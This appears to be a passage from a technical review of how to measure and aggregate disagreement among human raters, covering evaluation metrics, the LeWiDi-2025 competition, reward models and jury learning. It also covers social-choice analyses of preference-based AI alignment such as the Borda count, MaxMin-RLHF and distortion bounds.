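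The Manhattan distance can favour a wrong prediction when panels are small. Suppose 15% of people would call a comment offensive, and three random people rate it. A model that predicts the correct 15% gets an average distance of 0.37, while a model that predicts 0% gets a lower 0.30, because most panels of three contain nobody who objects. The soft Brier score and cross-entropy both favour the correct prediction. Researchers with only a few raters per item should therefore report one of these two scores alongside the Manhattan distance.

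Rating scales require the Wasserstein distance because the other measures ignore the order of the answers. However, it assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, and raters may not treat the steps as equal.

A model can score well on disputed items by predicting an even split for every item. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) therefore adds a rank correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement. A model that always predicts an even split can't rank items by disagreement, so it gains nothing on this measure.

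### Four things to score separately

| What the model predicts | Suitable score | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The mean | R² or squared error | Any disagreement between raters |
| The spread | Wasserstein or soft Brier score, plus correlation with real disagreement | Who holds which view |
| Each rater's own answer | Error for each rater, then averaged over raters | Whether the model learned more than who is strict |
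| Each group's mean | Size and direction of the error in each group | Disagreement within the group |

Raters' consistency limits how accurately a model can predict their individual answers. If raters repeat only 74% of their yes-or-no answers two weeks later, about what Abercrombie and colleagues found for offensive texts, even a perfect model could match at most about 85% of their answers.

Averaging over all raters gives large groups more influence on the score. In this invented example, 80% of raters belong to the larger group.

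| Model | Average error, larger group | Average error, smaller group | Average error, all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Model A has the lowest overall error but the highest error for the smaller group. A developer who compared only overall error would choose it.

The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose the smaller group rates every comment 0.5 points more offensive than the larger group does. A model that predicts the panel's mean perfectly will be 0.4 points too low for the smaller group and 0.1 too high for the larger one, even though its average error across the panel is zero.

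### A noise ceiling for each group

Small groups usually have fewer raters per item, which makes their average ratings noisier targets, so a model can score worse for a small group without being biased against it.

Researchers can set a ceiling for each group by applying the split-half method described earlier to that group's raters alone. Suppose 26 raters from one group and 4 from another judge each item, and the ratings of any two raters in the same group correlate at 0.34. The ceilings are then 0.96 and 0.82. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.80 with each group's true average rating will score 0.77 against the larger group's observed average and 0.66 against the smaller group's. Dividing each score by its ceiling gives 0.80 for both groups.

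For squared error, researchers can instead subtract the sampling noise. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, this noise adds 1.2²/26, or 0.06, to the squared error for the larger group, which has 26 raters per item, and 1.2²/4, or 0.36, for the smaller group, which has 4. A model with a true squared error of 0.10 for both groups would appear to have errors of 0.16 and 0.46. A simpler option is to score both groups on the same number of raters per item.

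Comparing several groups exaggerates the differences further, because chance makes some groups look better and others worse. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) recommends a correction that statisticians have used since the 1950s:

corrected variance between groups = observed variance − average squared standard error

Suppose a model's accuracy is 80%, 78%, 75% and 71% in four groups, with standard errors of 2, 2, 3 and 5 points. The variance of the four accuracies is 15.3. Subtracting the average squared standard error, 10.5, to correct for sampling error leaves 4.8, so the estimated standard deviation between groups falls from 3.9 points to 2.2. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) warns that developers who overestimate such gaps may adjust a model unnecessarily and make it worse for everyone.

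The corrections can also hide a real problem. If only four people from a group rated each item, there may be too little data to show whether the model fails that group, and the remedy is to recruit more raters from it.

### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

LeWiDi (Learning With Disagreements) is a series of competitions for models that predict disagreement. The third edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025), dropped accuracy-type scores and cross-entropy. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for one or more of its four datasets.

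| Dataset | Question for raters | Answers | Items | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic is this reply? | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
| MultiPICo (nine languages) | Is this reply ironic? | Yes or no | 18,778 | 506 |
| Paraphrase | Do two questions mean the same? | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Follows, contradicts or neutral (several allowed) | 500 | 4 |

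Task A was to predict the distribution of answers for each item, and Task B was to predict each rater's own answer. The organisers scored distributions by Wasserstein distance for the two rating scales and by Manhattan distance for the other datasets. They scored individual answers by error rate, or by the average distance between the predicted and actual answers as a share of the scale's length. Lower scores are better on all these measures.

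| Dataset and task | Best score | Opt-ICL (overall winner) | Most common answer | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, distribution | 0.746 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Irony, distribution | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Paraphrase, distribution | 0.983 | 1.200 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
| Inference, distribution | 0.233 | 0.449 | 0.595 | 0.676 |
| Sarcasm, individuals | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.352 |
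| Irony, individuals | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.316 | 0.499 |
| Paraphrase, individuals | 0.080 | 0.119 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| Inference, individuals | 0.124 | 0.270 | 0.345 | 0.497 |

Opt-ICL won both tasks overall. Its developers first trained a language model on more than 40 datasets in which raters often disagreed, and then on each competition dataset. To predict a rater's answer, they filled the prompt with as many of that person's earlier answers as would fit. Including these examples greatly improved the predictions, while adding demographic details made almost no difference. The runner-up, DeMeVa, used ten examples per rater.

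All three leading systems predicted individual raters' answers and then combined those predictions into a distribution. The third, twinhter, used the older model BERT and had the best scores on both small datasets, where the same four people rated every item and explained their answers. All three used these explanations, which often imply the answer, so the systems may lose part of their advantage on items without explanations.

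Irony was the hardest test of individual prediction. Opt-ICL got 28.9% of the answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that constant guess. The distribution score of 0.422 means the predicted share of raters who would see irony was off by 21 percentage points on average. Much of that error may be sampling noise. If 30% of people would find a reply ironic, a model that predicted exactly 30% would still miss the share in a panel of five by 17 points on average.

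A model can predict the distribution of ratings well and still predict individual answers poorly. The BoN Appetite Team beat the constant guess on the distribution of irony ratings (0.466) but got 41.4% of individual answers wrong, far more than the constant guess did.

Leonardelli and colleagues have doubts about their own measures. The largest possible Wasserstein distance depends on the length of the scale, so the best scores for sarcasm (0.746) and paraphrase (0.983) aren't directly comparable. Dividing each score by the length of its scale gives 0.15 and 0.10, which reverses their order. The organisers also see how best to score ratings on ordered scales, and whether modelling individuals or groups is useful at all, as open questions. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in training, so the results don't show how well the models would predict new people's ratings.

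### AI judges and reward models on disputed answers

Developers often use reward models, or language models prompted as judges, to score AI answers in place of people. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how well these scores match human opinion on open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 25 human ratings on a 1-to-5 scale for each of 750 answers, and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs.

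The target is the average human rating because two answers can get equally high average ratings even when raters disagree about which is better. A reward model that scores one of these answers much higher would train AI systems to favour it without good reason. The table gives rank correlations with this average.

| Scorer | All answers | Answers of similar quality | Most disputed 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
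| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Skywork reward model (version 0.2) | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (how probable it finds the answer) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The correlations were even lower for the most disputed 65% of pairs. GPT-4o's fell from 0.24 for all pairs to 0.03, and the Tulu model's fell from 0.40 to 0.17.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that these scorers match human judgement less well where people disagree, but the raw correlations overstate the difference. When ratings are spread across the whole scale, their average tends to lie near the middle, so disputed answers have similar averages, and each average is noisier. Both effects lower the correlation that any scorer could reach. Selecting answers of similar quality also narrows the range of averages. GPT-4o's drop from 0.43 to 0.37 is within the sampling error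 for about 120 answers.

The low scores on the full set are stronger evidence of a problem. Even if two raters correlated at only 0.15, the average of 25 raters would have a noise ceiling of about 0.90, roughly twice the best result in the table. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

### Whether rankings survive a change of raters

Many evaluations end in a ranking of AI systems. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, measure whether the ranking would stay the same with fewer raters. They draw random subsets of the raters, rank the systems again, and average the agreement with the full panel's ranking:

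stability = average of τ(full panel's ranking, subset's ranking)

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings place in the same order, minus the share they place in opposite orders. Six systems form 15 pairs, so if the rankings differ only in the order of two neighbours, τ is 14/15 − 1/15, or 0.87.

Their scoring method estimates each rater's error rates, as Dawid and Skene did, but keeps a probability for each possible label instead of choosing one label per answer. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, 30% of being partly correct and 10% of being wrong, it earns 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.75 points. A majority vote might give it the full point. A system's score is the average over its answers.

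The new method was compared with a majority vote on four datasets. The most informative was MT-Bench, in which 65 people judged six chatbots and agreed unanimously on only 16.6% of answers. The standard deviation of a chatbot's rank across subsets averaged 0.26 places under majority voting, 0.22 under Dawid-Skene and 0.20 under the new method. Two other datasets each compared only two systems, which every method always ranked in the same order. On the smallest dataset, with two raters and 39 answers, the new method was slightly less stable than a majority vote (0.59 against 0.50).

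The new method gives a modest gain on MT-Bench, and with the full panel it produced the same ranking as a majority vote. In simulations with five labels per item, stability was 0.991 for both the new method and Dawid-Skene, and 0.988 for a majority vote. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from modelling raters' errors, which Dawid-Skene already does.

A stable ranking can still be wrong for many people. If 70% of raters prefer system A and 30% prefer system B, random halves of a large panel will nearly always put A first, so stability will be close to 1. The method also assumes that each answer has one true quality, and Bonagiri and colleagues warn that it could obscure genuine minority views. Researchers should also rank the systems separately for each group of raters to find out whether the ranking depends on who is asked.

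### Signs of failure in a published model

A reviewer can check for most of these problems using the paper and its released predictions.

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The paper reports only accuracy or F1 against majority labels | The model may miss disagreement entirely |
| The model barely beats the most common answer, or the paper omits that comparison | The model has learned little about the items or the raters |
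| The model predicts similar disagreement for every item | It scores well on disputed items by hedging |
| The only score is the quantity the model was trained to minimise | The advantage may vanish under another measure |
| A score is clearly above the noise ceiling | Test answers leaked into training, or the ceiling is wrong |
| Predictions for one group are too low on most items | The training averages mainly reflect other people |
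| Group scores come without raters per item or standard errors | Sampling noise may explain the gap |
| All test raters also appear in the training data | The results may not hold for new users |
| One panel produced the ranking, with no resampling or group rankings | Different raters might choose another winner |

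## Combining different judgements into one decision

A model may correctly predict that 60% of readers will find a comment offensive, but the filter that uses the prediction must still block the comment or allow it. An AI system that gives everyone the same answer also has to choose one when its users want different things. Predicting each rater's judgement shows who will disagree with a decision, but whose judgement should prevail depends on the rule for combining the judgements.

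### How the rule changes the decision

Suppose a comment mocks a religious group, and a model predicts how offensive ten readers will find it on a scale from 0 to 4. It predicts a rating of 4 from each of the four readers who belong to the group and 1 from each of the other six. The site removes comments that score 2 or more. Members of the group make up 40% of this panel but only 10% of the site's users.

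| Rule | Result | What it assumes | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2, remove | A point on the scale means the same to everyone | People with mild views, if a few others give extreme ratings |
| Median or majority | 1, keep | Each person counts once, however strongly they feel | A minority with strong feelings |
| Mean weighted to the site's users | 1.3, keep | The site's users are the right population | Groups with few users on the site |
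| Protect the worst-off group | 4, remove | Harm is comparable between groups | The majority, even if its total loss is larger |
| Give affected people half the say | 2.5, remove | The site can tell whom a comment affects | Everyone else, whose votes count for less |
| Separate answer for each community | Hide from members, show to others | One person's answer doesn't affect other people | People harmed by what others can still read |

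The median and the majority share a row because the median reaches a fixed cut-off whenever more than half of the ratings do. The two methods can differ when the decision has more than two outcomes. For the ratings 0, 0, 2, 3 and 4, the median is 2 but the most common rating is 0.

Offensiveness ratings measure the harm of keeping a comment but not the harm of removing it. A rule that protects the most offended group will therefore favour removal, unless researchers also ask people what they lose when a site deletes harmless speech.

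Separate decisions for different readers work well for swearing, because those who dislike it can filter it out. But a post that reveals someone's home address needs a single decision, since hiding it only from the victim leaves everyone else able to read it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that adapting AI answers to each user may narrow the information people receive and reinforce what they already believe.

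### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed a system that makes developers choose whose ratings decide. It has five steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would rate a new comment, using the text, the rater's identity and the rater's demographic groups.
2. Choose the make-up of a jury, normally 12 seats, by characteristics such as gender, race and politics.
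3. For each new comment, fill the seats with randomly drawn raters who fit, and average their predicted ratings.
4. Repeat the draw to get 100 juries.
5. Take the median of the 100 averages as the verdict. On the scale from 0 to 4, a verdict of 1 or more means "toxic".

Suppose the model predicts that women will rate a comment 1.4 on average and men 0.7. A jury of six women and six men then gives an average of 1.05, and the comment is classed as toxic. Replacing one woman with a man lowers the average to 0.99 and reverses the decision. The system can search for the smallest change to the jury that reverses a decision, which shows developers how much the decision depends on the jury they chose. They can also vary the jury by topic, for example by adding women when a comment is about women.

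Jury learning is roughly a weighted mean with weights that developers set openly. Each jury's score is a mean, and the verdict is the median of many such scores, so it lies close to the mean rating of the chosen mix of people rather than their median rating. Taking the median protects the verdict against bad predictions for a few jurors, but not against errors that affect most of them.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed the choices of 16. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's mix of raters, which was 74% White. On average, the juries' decisions differed from a standard classifier's 13.6% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points between moderators. Two random raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments where the decision changed, and 37.2% of the time about the others.

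The new juries may not have caused all of these changes. The standard classifier learned from combined labels, while the jury system predicts each rater's judgement separately, so the two would sometimes disagree even with the same mix of raters. In a test on 550 panels of ten actual raters, the jury system's average error was 0.27 points and the standard classifier's was 0.41. Running the jury system with the dataset's original mix of raters would show how many decisions changed because of the moderators' choices.

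### What pooled preferences do to a reward model

Reward models combine judgements too, though developers rarely choose the rule. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer X to answer Y by 1 unit of value, while 40% prefer Y by 5 units. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, X wins 60% of comparisons, and the standard model sets

sX − sY = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41

The difference in mean value points the other way:

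0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

The reward model scores X 0.41 higher than Y, although Y is better by 1.4 units on average. The model can't learn that the minority cares five times as much, because each comparison records only which answer won. The 1.4 figure is also valid only if a unit means the same to both groups.

Training an AI system on these scores can enlarge the majority's advantage. In the standard method, the ideal result is

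new probability ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

where k sets how strongly training follows the reward model. If the system starts out equally likely to give X and Y, it gives X 60% of the time when k is 1, 88% when k is 5 and 98% when k is 10. A modest majority among raters then decides almost every answer.

Real raters are less consistent, which changes the result of the example. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that people sometimes choose the answer they like less, mostly when they value the two answers about equally. If the chance of choosing X is σ(value of X − value of Y), the 60% who prefer X pick it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who prefer Y almost always pick Y. X then wins 44% of comparisons, and the reward model favours Y by 0.24. Inconsistent choices therefore reveal something about how strong people's preferences are. If raters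 were three times as sensitive to differences in value, X would win 57% of comparisons and the model would favour X again.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when there are more than two answers, a reward model trained on pooled preferences ranks them by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average chance that it beats another answer. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each answer any score.

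Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Under the Borda count, B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the rule, but it can also help a minority. In this example, 40% of raters rank A last, while nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over answers with deeper but narrower support, and note that critics think it rewards blandness.

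Many developers replace each set of votes with the majority label before training, a step that looks like data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which changes the winner to A.

The Borda result also depends on which answers are in the comparison. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. Raters can exploit this. If the 60% who prefer A pretended to like C better than B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win.

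A reward model that scores many answers with shared weights can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees which is better. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this, which can happen when other comparisons influence the shared weights more than the comparison between those two answers does.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on everyone's pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, so poorer students miss information they need while most users are spared only a small annoyance. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover mean value from comparisons alone when the data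 don't record who made each comparison.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives answer A a mean μA and a standard deviation dA, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(μA − μB) / √(dA² + dB²)]

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. A large standard deviation marks an answer whose value seems to depend on something missing from the data, such as who is judging it. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores. For a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

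r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of d²)

A low r² suggests that the data mix different standards. The researchers tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together.

They then tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The cautious versions in the table score each answer at the first percentile of its predicted range.

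| Model trained on both kinds of data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range did not help by itself, since both versions gave harmful answers the higher score more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, which resembles protecting the worst-off. This experiment combined two sets of instructions, so it doesn't show how well the method handles groups with different values. The method also doesn't identify who disagrees.

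### Reward models for several groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to learn separate preferences for different groups of raters and protect the group that fares worst. The method assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its raters' choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the AI system to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards.

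The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with conflicting preferences and varied the size of each group. A group's win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by that group's preference, favoured the trained system over the original.

| Training | Reward model accuracy, larger group | Reward model accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
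| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

With a 10:1 split, the single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices worse than a coin toss. MaxMin-RLHF raised that group's win rate without lowering the larger group's. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so any one could be off by several points, but the smaller group also did better with MaxMin-RLHF on the other two pairs of preferences. Real groups overlap far more than these simulated ones, which the method separated perfectly.

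The method also has to compare reward between groups, but comparisons within a group can't provide a common scale because they determine only the differences between scores. If 10 were added to every score in one group's model, the model would fit that group's choices equally well, but the change could affect which group counts as worst off.

More recent work measures the loss in average value directly. Gölz and colleagues define distortion as

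distortion = best achievable average value / average value achieved

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people get half the value that was possible. Values are on a scale from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. When β is large and each person makes one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about β/2. For standard reward-model training, the worst-case distortion is at least twice that, and it can grow exponentially with β when the trained system has to stay close to the original.

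Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lower limit. It uses no reward model and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in an average comparison. In the example with A, B and C, it always gives A. If majorities instead preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would vary its answers. But its guarantee covers the average over all users, so a small group can still do badly.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to many groups at once, including overlapping ones. Its algorithm, GLHF, keeps a separate mix of answers for each group. A young parent, for example, receives a weighted blend of the mixes for young people and for parents. Each comparison updates the mixes for every group the rater belongs to.

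The researchers tested GLHF on two sets of ratings. In the first, 3,369 people rated four coffees. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The algorithms learned from one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers measured value with held-out ratings. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group.

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
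|---|---|---|
| GLHF, adapted to each person's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF, one mix for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The group of coffee drinkers that Nash learning served worst could have got 28% more value from the best fixed mix for that group. Handing out coffees at random served that group better than either method that learned a single mix for everyone, because catering to the average made some groups worse off.

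The researchers chose the groups after looking at a reserved part of the data, and included some with unusual preferences. The gains may be smaller for groups chosen without that information. GLHF also requires information about each user's groups and has to give different users different answers, so it can't help a filter that makes one decision for everybody.

Other methods adjust how much each group's preferences count:

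- *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) estimates from comparisons how large each group of raters could be, and makes the system's answers roughly proportional to those sizes. If an answer beats one rival 70% of the time and another 40% of the time, at most 40% of consistent raters can have it as their favourite.
- *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that maximising mean value can leave a group's needs unmet even when the available feedback budget could meet every group's needs. Giving some groups more weight can fix this.
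- *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains separate models for minorities on the comparisons where they differ from a general reward model, but gives less weight to the largest differences to avoid an overly biased model. This may remove errors, but it also mutes a minority where it disagrees most.

Collecting slightly more data from each person would help several of these methods. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split into two opposed camps. Developers could then choose a rule that avoids polarising answers.

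### Which perspectives should count

One argument for keeping all raters' perspectives is that majority labels discard some of them. Xu and Jurgens point out that true experts may be outnumbered on a hard task, and that majority votes can obscure minority views and produce biased models. Some researchers go further and hold that no rater's answer to a subjective question is more valid than another's.

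*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* rejects that last step because every dataset contains mistakes. It proposes that the task should determine how researchers treat disagreement. If raters count how often a name appears in a document, disagreement is error. If they judge whether a post is sexist, their answers draw on experience and belief, so researchers should keep the differences.

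Careless errors are easier to detect than prejudice, because asking the same people again reveals many of them, whereas prejudiced raters can answer consistently. In the ratings of anti-Black posts discussed earlier, people with more racist beliefs found the posts less offensive, and a model of individual raters would reproduce that opinion as accurately as any other. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. They recommend publishing the make-up of every jury so that people affected by the model can object.

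*Position* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, accepts the criticism of training on a single average but argues that developers should put a non-negotiable minimum standard first. It acknowledges that this standard would exclude a vast range of people's actual preferences. Such a standard could protect a minority from a prejudiced majority, which neither a majority vote nor a representative jury can guarantee.

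As with prescriptive labelling, the result depends on who writes the rule, and a precise rule can be a bad one. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* describes a study of television violence in which researchers pursued high agreement between raters. The raters did agree with each other, but the researchers ended up placing *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have agreed with.

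The two sides disagree more about how to use the ratings in a decision than about the ratings themselves. A developer can keep every rating to learn whom a decision will upset, without counting every rating in the decision. A minimum standard is easiest to defend where a decision threatens someone's safety or basic rights, and hardest where people differ over taste, humour or politeness. Cases such as insults to a religion fall in between, with some people seeing harm and others seeing legitimate criticism. Collecting more ratings can't settle those cases, because the dispute is about which existing ratings should count.

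Developers who choose a rule also need to decide what result would count as unfair. Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness evaluations in this field describe differences between groups without judging whether they are unfair. For example, evaluators might report that a filter's errors are 0.3 points larger for one group, but not whether that gap should stop the filter's release.
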